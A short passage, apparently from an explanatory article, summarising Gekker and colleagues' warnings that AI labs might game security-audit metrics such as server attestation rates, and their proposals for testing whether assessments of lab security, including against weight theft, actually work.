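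Badly chosen requirements could make matters worse. Gekker and colleagues warn that companies may optimise for whatever an auditor measures without improving their defences. Suppose a rule requires 99% of a lab's declared servers to pass attestation. A lab that declares 500 servers, 20 of which fail, has a pass rate of 96%. It could reach 100% by fixing the 20 servers or by leaving them off the list.

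Gekker and colleagues want researchers to study whether assessments work by testing whether different assessors reach the same conclusions about a lab, and whether labs that score well have fewer security incidents. The second test will be difficult for weight theft, because a high-scoring lab with no known thefts may have failed to notice one.
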